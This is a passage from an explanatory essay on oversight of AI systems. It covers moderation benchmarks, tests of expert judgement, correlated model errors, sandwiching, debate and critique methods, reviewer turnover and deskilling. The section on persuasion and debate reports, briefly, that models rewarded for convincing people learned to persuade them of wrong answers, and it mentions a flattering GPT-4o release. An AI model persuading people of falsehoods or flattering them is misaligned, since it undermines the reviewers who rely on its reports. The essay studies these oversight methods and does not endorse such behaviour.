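The newer ModerationBench uses posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts themselves under Bluesky's policy, then compared several models with the platform's own decisions. Bluesky already uses software to assign six of the main labels, such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

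In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 27 broke the rules. Bluesky had caught about three of them, with no false alarms. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught about 18 but also raised about 15 false alarms. Bluesky's F1 score was 0.22 and Gemini's was 0.60. With only 27 violations in the sample, Gemini's true catch rate could easily be anywhere from half to four-fifths, but the gap between it and Bluesky is too large to be luck.

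This doesn't show that Gemini judges a post better than a moderator who reads it. Bluesky's moderators may never have opened most of the posts the platform missed, and the model's advantage may only be that it can read every post, for around a cent each. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that ModerationBench has no labels from expert moderators. Its reference answers come from careful researchers.

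Using AI to review every post could produce many false alarms. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or nearly four million a day. If Gemini's false alarm rate held for all of them, it would wrongly flag about 55,000 posts a day.

When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models only short descriptions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Röttger and colleagues had similarly found that agreement among people improved only when they got detailed guidelines. Review based on written procedures seems to suit both models and people, because both did better with detailed rules.

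But some decisions depend on knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it as an insult. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community's majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on the kappa scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. They did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities, where nearly every score was negative.

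About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two of the systems beat that, and only after the researchers added explanations of the two uses to the prompt. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

The explanations helped some models and hurt others, but they more reliably changed the reasons the models gave. Words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", appeared in those reasons whether or not the decision changed. A manager who read the reasons would have thought the models had understood the policy.

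The audit used models from around 2024, so it doesn't refute Meta's claim that its new systems understand slang and niche subcultures. It also didn't test ordinary moderators, who might have done just as badly in 20 seconds. And the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a moderator or model that sees only the post usually can't know. Still, a company that claims its AI understands subcultures should be able to prove it by passing a test like this one.

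Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to replacing moderators even with an accurate model. They argue that moderators discuss hard cases with one another and adjust the rules to match what the community has come to accept. A model can't take responsibility for a decision, and once it applies the rules, people may start writing rules that suit it. The argument is strong for volunteer moderators and for the team at FanBase, who spent hours debating individual chat rooms. It is weaker for Miguel at Cognizant, because his managers had already removed nearly all the deliberation before any machine was introduced.

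### Can AI do the experts' work?

In PRBench, AI graders agreed with legal and financial professionals about as closely as the professionals agreed with each other, but the graders were applying criteria that experts had already written. Doing the expert's job from general instructions is harder.

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the written guidelines for five labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, with 200 items per task. Human experts had already agreed on the answers. Four models that answer without extended reasoning averaged between 64% and 69%, but they scored about 85% on one legal task and about 45% on the other.

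Asking these models to think step by step slightly lowered their average scores. Two models built for long reasoning did a little better, but in most comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suspected that the models misread the specialised guidelines, in which case more reasoning would compound the error.

These models are at least a year and a half old, and current ones are much stronger. The scores also exaggerate the gap between the models and an individual expert, because Tseng and colleagues compared each model with a consensus of experts, which a single expert wouldn't always have matched. They also didn't test any lay reviewers, so a model that scored 65% may still have been the best cheap option.

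*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a more recent test of whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a worse one, a task where even experts struggle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then kept only confident judgements about pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

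The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so 77% of the time, and report that the other models scored as low as about 41%. The margin of error on each score is about ten points either way. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. These models can do a day's programming by themselves, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement of this kind.

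Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the questions differed, so to average 60% overall, it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. If that is the reason, models share a weakness that could plausibly be fixed, though 18 pairs is a small sample.

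The human researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before any discussion or filtering, barely better than chance. It rose to 68% after discussion and the confidence filter, and to 77% when only clear differences in score were kept. So the test covers the proposals that experts find easiest to agree on, and those experts had a chance to correct each other's misreadings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

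*TasteVal* (October 2026) found the opposite result when it compared AI systems with 24 human experts at designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, even though at least two experts attempted each task and only their best attempt counted. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first.

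Feedback can explain why the two results differ. In *TasteVal*, participants had a compute budget and an AI coder, so they could run an experiment and learn from the outcome. *TASTE* provides no feedback after the choice. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition included quick, clear feedback, and AI systems also seem to do best where the task provides it. Unfortunately, companies most want expert judgement where feedback is slow or absent.

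### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand reviewers

A platform that replaces its moderators with a model can run as many copies as it likes, but every copy has the same parameters, learned from the same text, and so has the same gaps. Two runs can differ because the software usually picks each next word partly at random, but this randomness changes the wording more than the knowledge behind it. Chance and Chang ran each model three times on the same posts, and three of the five models that could explain their decisions gave identical explanations every time.

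A majority vote over repeated runs therefore removes occasional slips but not the errors that most runs share. A large panel of people who all find the same items hard has the same weakness.

Buying models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for a company that wants a second opinion, because it would naturally choose two of the best models.

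One likely cause is that the companies train on much of the same text from the internet, and sometimes on one another's outputs. In Levi and colleagues' brand safety test, all six models, from three companies, put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, while the human reviewer got it right. In another case, a human reviewer missed that a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, belonged under death and injury, and every model got it right. People and models seem to make different mistakes, which makes a person a more useful second opinion than another model, even if the person is less accurate overall.

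Models can correct some of each other's errors through discussion. When Tseng and colleagues had three models discuss their labels for up to two rounds, accuracy rose on all five tasks. But the researchers treated an item as uncorrectable if none of the three models had started with the right answer. Agreement among the models became nearly perfect, far higher than their accuracy. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label, even when another model had given the right answer.

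Mistakes in automated review are also more dangerous for Meta because the same error can affect many posts. Suppose moderators don't know a new piece of slang. Some will remove posts that use it, others will leave them up, and a few will ask a colleague. A single model is likely to treat nearly all of those posts the same way, and it will probably repeat the decision if it also handles the appeal. A related problem arises when one model grades another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

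An error that a model makes every time is also easier to correct than one shared by thousands of moderators. Somebody still has to notice it, but it is easy to reproduce, and correcting it once corrects it everywhere. With moderators, a company would have to retrain all of them and rely on them to remember.

### Sandwiching

A company can try to improve ordinary reviewers instead of replacing them. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), tests whether this works. The name refers to the AI model's place between two groups of people, one that knows less than the model about a subject and one that knows more. The group that knows less works with the model, and the group that knows more then marks the results. For example, a company might give a generalist contractor an AI assistant, ask the contractor to check medical answers, and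 only then bring in doctors to score the contractor's verdicts.

If unaided contractors are right 60% of the time, doctors 90% and contractors with AI 75%, the assistance has closed half of the gap:

share of gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided) = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%

Whether this is a success depends on how well the AI does by itself. If it is right 80% of the time, the contractors are lowering its accuracy, and the company could save money by using the AI alone. A sandwiching experiment therefore needs scores for the unaided person, the AI alone, the two together and the expert.

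Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from school and professional exams, and others were about a long passage that the participants didn't have time to read. People using the model did substantially better than people alone and better than the model alone.

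That isn't the usual result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI. It tended to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled the AI at the wrong moments. This is discouraging for sandwiching, where the AI is better than the reviewer by design. But most of these experiments gave people a recommendation to accept or reject, and other kinds of help may work better.

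### When does help turn into persuasion?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared ways of helping people check whether AI-written statements were true. An AI assistant researched each statement first, and its help made people more accurate overall. But when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. Showing them only the search results and the evidence led to more appropriate trust.

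An explanation can make review worse because a model can write a fluent one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. It makes reviewers more confident without giving them much information. A source is harder to fake if the reviewer can open it. The reviewer also has to think to get from the source to a verdict, and that is when people notice that something doesn't fit.

Debate deals with the same problem by giving the reviewer two advisers who argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's misleading claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where many people already have strong opinions. Some participants talked to two opposing AI advisers and others to only one. Debate improved the accuracy of judgements by 4 to 10 percentage points. On the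 COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, but sceptics who had begun with the wrong answer, and so most needed the help, gained only about 5.

The gains are larger when the advisers can see something the reviewer can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the human judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

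It is hard to know how far this applies to real oversight. A verified quotation from a story often settles the question, but there is no comparable evidence for a claim that a medical treatment is safe or a research proposal is promising. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, at least when the adviser had to argue for an answer chosen at random. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

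The truth seems to be a little easier to defend when a model trained to persuade has an opponent. Wen and colleagues showed that a model rewarded for convincing hurried people becomes better at convincing them of wrong answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also rewarded models for convincing a judge, but gave them an opponent. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge, also a language model, became more accurate. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve the judge's accuracy.

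Critiques are a simpler kind of help. One model lists what is wrong with an answer, and the reviewer decides whether the complaints are justified. OpenAI trained a model to critique code. According to McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, it caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

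The critic also invented bugs, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors helped, even though the AI was better at finding bugs, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer can check a report that a function fails on an empty list by running the function on one, but can't check the criticism that an argument is unconvincing by running anything.

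A critique can help a lay reviewer catch a flaw they would have missed, provided they can recognise it once somebody points it out. A generalist who would never have noticed that a summary of laboratory methods left out the best one can look that method up after a critic names it. But if the critic doesn't know the method either, the summary will pass. Debate has the same limit. If two advisers have never heard of the method, their arguments over which summary is better won't tell the reviewer that both leave it out.

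## Which design copes better when people leave?

A biologist who knew the missing laboratory method would notice that both summaries had left it out, unless she resigned last month. How much harm departures do to an oversight pipeline depends on how often people leave and how long their posts then stay empty. Multiplying the two gives the average loss of capacity:

share of capacity lost = share of posts vacated per year × years needed to fill one

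Suppose a company has 100 interchangeable reviewers and five scarce experts. Half of the reviewers leave each year, and recruiting and training each replacement takes four weeks. Only 15% of the experts leave each year, but finding and preparing a new one takes 18 months.

| | 100 reviewers | 5 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected departures per year | 50 | 0.75 |
| Average capacity lost | 0.5 × 4/52 ≈ 4% | 0.15 × 1.5 = 22.5% |
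| Chance that at least one person leaves in a year | Almost 100% | 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% |

The experts leave less than a third as often, but their team loses almost six times as much of its capacity. To cut that loss to 4%, the company would have to replace each expert who leaves in about 13 weeks, or keep the five satisfied enough that only one left every eight years.

A team of five experts is 22.5% short on average, but at any given time it is missing nobody, one person or two. If the only Khmer speaker leaves, nobody can test the model in Khmer for a year and a half. The pool of 100 reviewers will have more than ten empty posts less than 1% of the time, provided that people leave independently.

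Reviewers sometimes leave in large numbers at once. xAI laid off a third of its annotation team on one Friday night, and some of Meta's moderation teams have reportedly lost half their staff or more. If a pool of 100 reviewers loses 50 at once, and the company can train only ten people at a time for four weeks each, it needs 20 weeks to refill the pool.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer with four weeks' training is as good as the one who left.

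### How many moderators leave, and why?

Good figures on turnover among moderators and annotators are scarce. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, reports a voluntary attrition rate of 26.6% for 2025 in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with American regulators. That rate excludes dismissals and anyone who had worked there for 180 days or less. It also covers the whole company, and many of its roughly 65,500 staff work in customer service.

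A turnover rate that leaves out employees' first 180 days can miss many departures. Suppose 266 established employees leave a company in a year, and 30% of new recruits quit within their first six months. The company has to hire 380 people to replace the 266, because 114 of the recruits will quit. Those 114 bring total departures to 380, 43% more than the rate would count.

Investors sued TaskUs, alleging that when it first sold shares in 2021, it advertised low attrition while many employees were leaving. BFA (2025), the law firm that brought the case, announced a proposed settlement of $17.5 million, which doesn't establish that the investors were right.

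Moderators' distress is better documented than their departures. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. On a standard questionnaire, 55% had scores indicating moderate-to-severe or severe psychological distress. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 found in an earlier survey of 160 moderators elsewhere.

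The participants volunteered through online groups for moderators, and people who had suffered may have been more willing to take part. Comparing regions is also difficult. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) found little agreement among researchers on what to measure, and serious gaps in the testing of questionnaires in the countries where much content review is done.

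Among the TikTok moderators in the African survey, those who had left were more distressed than those still in the job, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2. The harm may last for years, or the most distressed people may be the ones who leave. Losing an income could also contribute, since former moderators with other jobs scored about four points lower than those without. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't separate these explanations. It also found that people who had done the work for longer had lower wellbeing, which is a problem for companies that hope to turn moderators into experts by keeping them for years.

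Most of the evidence on pay and contracts is testimony. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana earned a basic wage of £65 a month, and that bonuses can make up a quarter of a moderator's salary. Meta told the reporters that it requires its contractors to pay fairly. Moderators interviewed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* said bonuses made up as much as half of their pay, and described insecure contracts and targets that kept rising. The union campaigns on their behalf, so it isn't a neutral source, but the moderators' accounts fit what reporters and academics have heard elsewhere.

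Bad conditions can also keep people in a job. Many of the moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed had moved to another country for the work, and some said their permits had expired while their employer was supposedly renewing them. A woman in Honduras who moderated the dating app Grindr told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) that her illness made it hard to look for another job. She eventually left with anxiety and depression. Turnover may therefore be low only because people find it hard to leave.

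Interchangeability gives the company less reason to do anything about this. At the Ghanaian basic wage, four weeks of a trainee's time costs about £60. A manager who considers only that cost will find it cheaper to replace people than to pay for decent counselling.

Managers sometimes create a scarce expert by accident, too. One moderator told UNI Global Union about a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker, believing that this person was the best at judging it. The team came to depend on that worker, who got no break from the material and so had a strong reason to leave.

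### Strict shops and a phone factory

Researchers have tested whether written procedures soften the effect of turnover in work other than oversight. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the American stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the effect depended on process conformance, meaning how firmly managers made staff follow the standard procedures. Turnover did considerable damage in stores where managers were lax, but didn't hurt performance where they were strict.

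This is the best evidence that procedures protect an organisation when people leave. It comes from observing stores rather than randomly assigning some managers to be strict, so the strict managers may also have been better at other things. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. That would include checking posts against a list of slurs, but not finding a new way to attack a model.

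Even on known tasks, the protection may fail when turnover is high. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) examined 30 divisions of a single agency. On tasks with strict rules, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. A few departures may make room for better people, but in a team of mostly newcomers, there are few experienced colleagues to ask for help.

A study of a Chinese electronics factory is more worrying, because the quality checks there missed the damage. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) traced nearly 50 million mobile devices back to the assembly line and week that produced them. Assembly work is highly standardised, and every device had passed strict tests before it left the factory. Workers tended to quit just after payday. Over the next four years, devices made in the week after payday needed repair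 or replacement 10.2% more often than devices made in the week before payday, when few workers quit.

The increase is relative, so a failure rate of 5% would become about 5.5%. After allowing for workloads and component quality, Moon and colleagues attribute most of it to turnover. The estimate depends on payday affecting the devices only through the people who quit, though workers who stayed may also have been less careful that week. But devices from lines with more turnover also failed an estimated 2% to 3% more often in other weeks.

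The flaws were tiny, such as a slightly misplaced battery or a soldered joint that failed after months of use. Labels for training AI models could have the same problem. A new annotator who knows the guidelines but not yet the difficult cases may pass every audit, and the company may discover the errors only when a model trained on those labels behaves oddly. Ton and Huckman measured profit and service, so their study would probably miss damage that takes years to appear.

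### When a star scientist dies

Expert departures are harder to study, partly because experts often leave a place that is already in trouble. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators hadn't died. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

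The loss per co-author is small, but these scientists had about 47 co-authors on average. If the co-authors were equally productive, their combined loss would equal the whole output of two to four co-authors, in addition to everything the dead scientist would have written.

Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than those who worked on other topics. But the loss was no greater when the star had been well connected to the people who award research grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, which is harder to replace than an introduction to a funder.

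The study measured colleagues' publications, not how the star's employer coped. The stars also died suddenly, so they had no chance to hand over their work. A red-teamer who gives three months' notice can write down which attacks worked and introduce a successor to the right people. If Polanyi was right about tacit knowledge, some of the red-teamer's skill will still be lost.

Losing a star also had an upside. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that scientists who had never worked with the star published much more in the field afterwards. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. A small expert team may likewise share the blind spots of its most respected member and start looking in new places once that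 person leaves. But this only helps if new people can join, and a company that needs 18 months to find an expert has few outsiders to bring in.

### Resignations at AI companies

Several prominent safety researchers have left AI companies since 2024. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune that August that about half of the roughly 30 people there who worked on the risks of very advanced AI had gone. In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI broke up his team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for such systems. Researchers have also left Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards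 research team and left in February 2026.

The effect of these resignations on the safety of the companies' models is mostly unknown. They may not explain the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI launched it despite some testers' unease and might have done the same if a bigger team had raised concerns.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and continued similar research there, so his expertise stayed in the field, unlike that of the researchers whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied. Departures like his matter most to whoever has to oversee the models that the departing researcher knew well.

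A well-known researcher who resigns can at least tell the public why. The African moderators had signed non-disclosure agreements that forbade them to discuss the work or name the platform. When moderators under such agreements leave, outsiders are much less likely to learn that something is wrong with the pipeline.

### When a new threat isn't in the rules

A fully staffed pool of interchangeable reviewers can still miss every case that its rules don't cover. Suppose people invent a coded insult and use it in 1,000 posts a day, and the platform's rules don't cover it. Reviewers who follow the rules will leave up all 1,000 posts, whether 100 reviewers are at work or 96, because they all have the same instructions. Some may recognise the insult but, like Miguel at Cognizant, have no rule that lets them act on it.

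Posts with the insult stay up until somebody notices the gap in the rules and writes a new one. If noticing takes 30 days and writing the rule takes two, the platform leaves up 32,000 of these posts. If the people who look for such gaps have left and noticing takes 60 days, it leaves up 62,000. The pool's accuracy on everything else stays the same, so the problem won't show up in the usual weekly scores.

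The weakness in the 4% figure is that reviewers are easy to replace only while experts keep their rules up to date. When a policy writer leaves, the existing rules still work for a while, but in moderation they soon become outdated. Ton and Huckman's strict stores had less of this problem because customers rarely invent new ways to deceive the staff.

How well a team of experts copes with a departure depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. If one of the five specialists in the red-teaming example left, the team's chance of finding a flaw would fall only from 83% to 76%, because each of the others could also find it. But if only one of the five knew enough to find the flaw, her departure would cut the chance from 30% to zero. A company can protect itself by having at least two people learn each rare skill, though it has to pay two people for work that one could do.

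A pool of interchangeable reviewers copes better with losing people, as long as the work stays the same. When the work changes, the company needs experts whichever design it has chosen.

### Where do experts come from?

Colonoscopy is a useful example of how people acquire a trained eye, because hospitals record what each doctor finds. The doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

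*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that put the experience needed for an adequate adenoma detection rate at 325 examinations of men and 539 of women. At ten examinations a week, 539 would take about a year. Most examinations are routine, and in a typical clinic the doctor finds no adenoma in about seven out of ten, but trainees learn from these what a healthy bowel looks like.

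More experience doesn't necessarily bring more skill. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, doctors who had done fewer than 1,000 examinations found polyps slightly more often than those who had done more. The less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of what they saw, and their patients differed somewhat from those of the other doctors.

Routine work also produces experts in moderation and labelling, since some of the people who do it turn out to be unusually good. If an AI takes over that work, fewer people get the chance to become experts. Suppose that one new moderator in 20 becomes good enough to join the policy experts. A pool of 1,000 with 50% turnover takes on 500 people a year, so it produces 25 future experts a year. If AI takes nine-tenths of the work and the pool shrinks to 100, it produces two or three a year. A team of 20 experts with 15%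 turnover needs three replacements a year.

The company wouldn't notice for some time, because its current experts would still be there. It could hire from its competitors, but they may have automated the same jobs. It could also let trainees practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would give them the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered essential. But the company would then be paying trainees for decisions it doesn't need, and a manager looking for savings is likely to cut that training first.

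### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who already have the skill might also lose it if an AI does part of the looking for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that began to use software that marks possible polyps on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

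The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it afterwards. That is six fewer patients in every hundred, with a margin of error from about two to ten.

The rate may have fallen because the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp and were looking less actively themselves. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly giving the software to some doctors and not others. Patients in the later period were a little younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the drop remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that seasonal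 variation or other changes over time could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though these are too rare for a study of this size to detect a small decline.

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

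| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their higher detection rate afterwards mostly disappears after adjusting for differences between their patients, so they had neither clearly learned from the software nor become worse. This result is less certain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the trial suggests that a loss of that size doesn't usually last, although it counted polyps rather than adenomas.

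The studies also looked at different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer who checks an AI's decisions in the morning and judges cases alone in the afternoon is in the Polish doctors' position.

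Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. Some of the AI software's developers were on the research team. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further after the software arrived, while weaker ones stayed about the same. This suggests that years of using an AI assistant won't necessarily turn a weak reviewer into a strong one.

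The Norwegian trial required even its less experienced doctors to have done at least 100 colonoscopies, and it measured their performance without AI before giving them the software. The Polish doctors had decades of practice. Neither study included trainees who had AI from their first day and then had to manage without it, the position of a moderator or programmer starting work now.

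## How can a pipeline combine ordinary reviewers and experts?

Experts are slow to replace, and automation may cut the supply of new ones, so a company has to choose what its experts spend their time on. Most pipelines leave nearly every item to ordinary reviewers or software and use experts for some of these jobs:

- Writing rules. A rule affects every later decision, so an hour spent here goes a long way, but only on cases the expert foresaw.
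- Planting test items. The expert supplies items with known answers, and the company mixes them into the normal queue to see who gets them right.
- Settling disputes. When two reviewers disagree, the expert decides.
- Taking escalated cases. Ordinary reviewers pass on items that they have flagged or aren't sure about.
- Auditing random samples. The expert rechecks items whether or not anybody had doubts about them.

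An expert who only settles disputes and takes escalated cases depends on ordinary reviewers to notice that something may be wrong. If they all pass a coded insult without hesitation, the expert never sees it. Random audits can find such cases, but they are inefficient when problems are rare.

### 10,000 items and 600 expert checks

Suppose a platform has 10,000 items to review, and 100 of them break its rules. Ordinary reviewers check every item, catching 80% of the violations and wrongly flagging 5% of the acceptable items, which leaves 20 misses and 495 false alarms. Experts catch 95% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable items, but they have time to review only 600 items.

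The obvious plan is to send the experts all 575 flagged items (80 violations and 495 false alarms) and let them make the final decision:

| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers alone | 20 | 495 |
| Experts decide on the flagged items | 20 + 4 = 24 | about 5 |

The experts correctly clear acceptable posts from 490 users. But they also wrongly clear 5% of the 80 real violations they see, so misses rise from 20 to 24. Adding the experts lets more violations through, even though they are better than the ordinary reviewers on both kinds of error, because they never see the 20 violations that the ordinary reviewers passed.

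The experts have 25 checks left. The 9,425 unflagged items contain 20 misses, or about one in 470. If the experts check 25 of these items at random, they will find 25 × 20/9,425 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 misses on average, or about one for every 20 samples of this size.

Random audits are more useful for estimating how many violations get through. But even if 25 checks find nothing, the miss rate could be as high as 11%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss in this example, the experts would need to check about 1,500 unflagged items, or 25 from each of 60 batches. A platform should therefore pool its audits over months before drawing any conclusion from them.

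This assumes that experts' errors are independent of ordinary reviewers' errors. They are probably correlated, as reviewers' errors usually are. The 495 false alarms looked like violations to an ordinary reviewer, and some will look like violations to an expert too. If the experts saw all 9,900 acceptable items, they would wrongly flag 99 of them. If half of those 99 were among the 495, about 50 false alarms would remain instead of five.

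The number of misses depends much less on this assumption. The experts would miss five of the 100 violations if they saw them all. Total misses are therefore between 20 and 25, depending on how many of those five the ordinary reviewers had flagged.

Improving the ordinary reviewers reduces misses far more than improving the experts does. If the ordinary reviewers caught 90% of violations instead of 80%, they would flag 585 items, which the experts could still handle, and misses would fall from 24 to 14 or 15. Raising the experts' catch rate from 95% to 99% would only reduce misses to about 21. A platform that worries most about misses may therefore get more from its experts by having them write better rules and train the ordinary reviewers.

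Telling the ordinary reviewers to be stricter is a riskier way to get the same improvement. If they caught 90% of violations but wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable items, they would send the experts 1,080 items, almost twice as many as the experts can check.

The platform could also use the 25 spare checks on items that are more likely to be misses. Suppose software can pick out 250 unflagged items that include ten of the 20 misses. Checking 25 of those would find about one miss on average, nearly 20 times as many as checking 25 unflagged items at random.

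### Which scans need a second radiologist?

The best evidence that software can choose well comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan, even though radiologists are in short supply. The second reader finds only about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

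Lång and colleagues' MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The scores ran from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the scan without the marks first.

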